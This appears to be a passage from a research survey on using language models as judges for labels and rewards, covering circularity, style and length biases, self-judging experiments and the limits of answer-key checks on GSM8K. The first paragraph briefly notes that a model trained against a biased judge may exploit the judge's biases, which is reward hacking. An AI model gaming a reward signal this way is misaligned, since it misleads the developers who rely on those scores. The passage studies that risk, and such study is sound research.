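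*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a similar problem in information retrieval, where search systems trained on labels from a language model learn to produce what an AI judge considers relevant. The paper calls this "circularity." For alignment, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) raises the concern that models trained with a biased judge as the reward may exploit the judge's biases instead of improving their answers.

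These biases can be large. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style-bias scores between 0.10 and 0.76 before any mitigation, and notes that this could disadvantage models trained on text with little markdown formatting. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), researchers added 50 high-scoring examples to 1,000 ordinary training examples. The trained models scored between about 8.73 and 8.79 whether the added examples were clean or deliberately biased, so the scores could not be used to tell which kind a model had learned from. In the same study, however, judges gave nearly all types of biased answers lower average scores than clean ones.

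Using the same model to clean the labels and judge the results doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Yeh and Li tested a cleaning method in which GPT-4o chose which labels to drop, and the same version of GPT-4o then judged the trained models. That method won or tied in only 49% of comparisons on the HH data and 47% on HelpSteer2. A second judge, like the one used for MultiPref, helps detect a bias peculiar to one model, but not a bias toward long or confident answers that both judges share.

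The GSM8K results for ILR and noise-corrected GRPO avoid this problem because a program compares the final number with the answer key. But a mathematics problem has one right answer, so these results can't show whether a method would preserve an 80 to 20 split in people's preferences. Testing that on natural data would require many careful labels for each pair. Even with 100 people per pair, the measured split would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.
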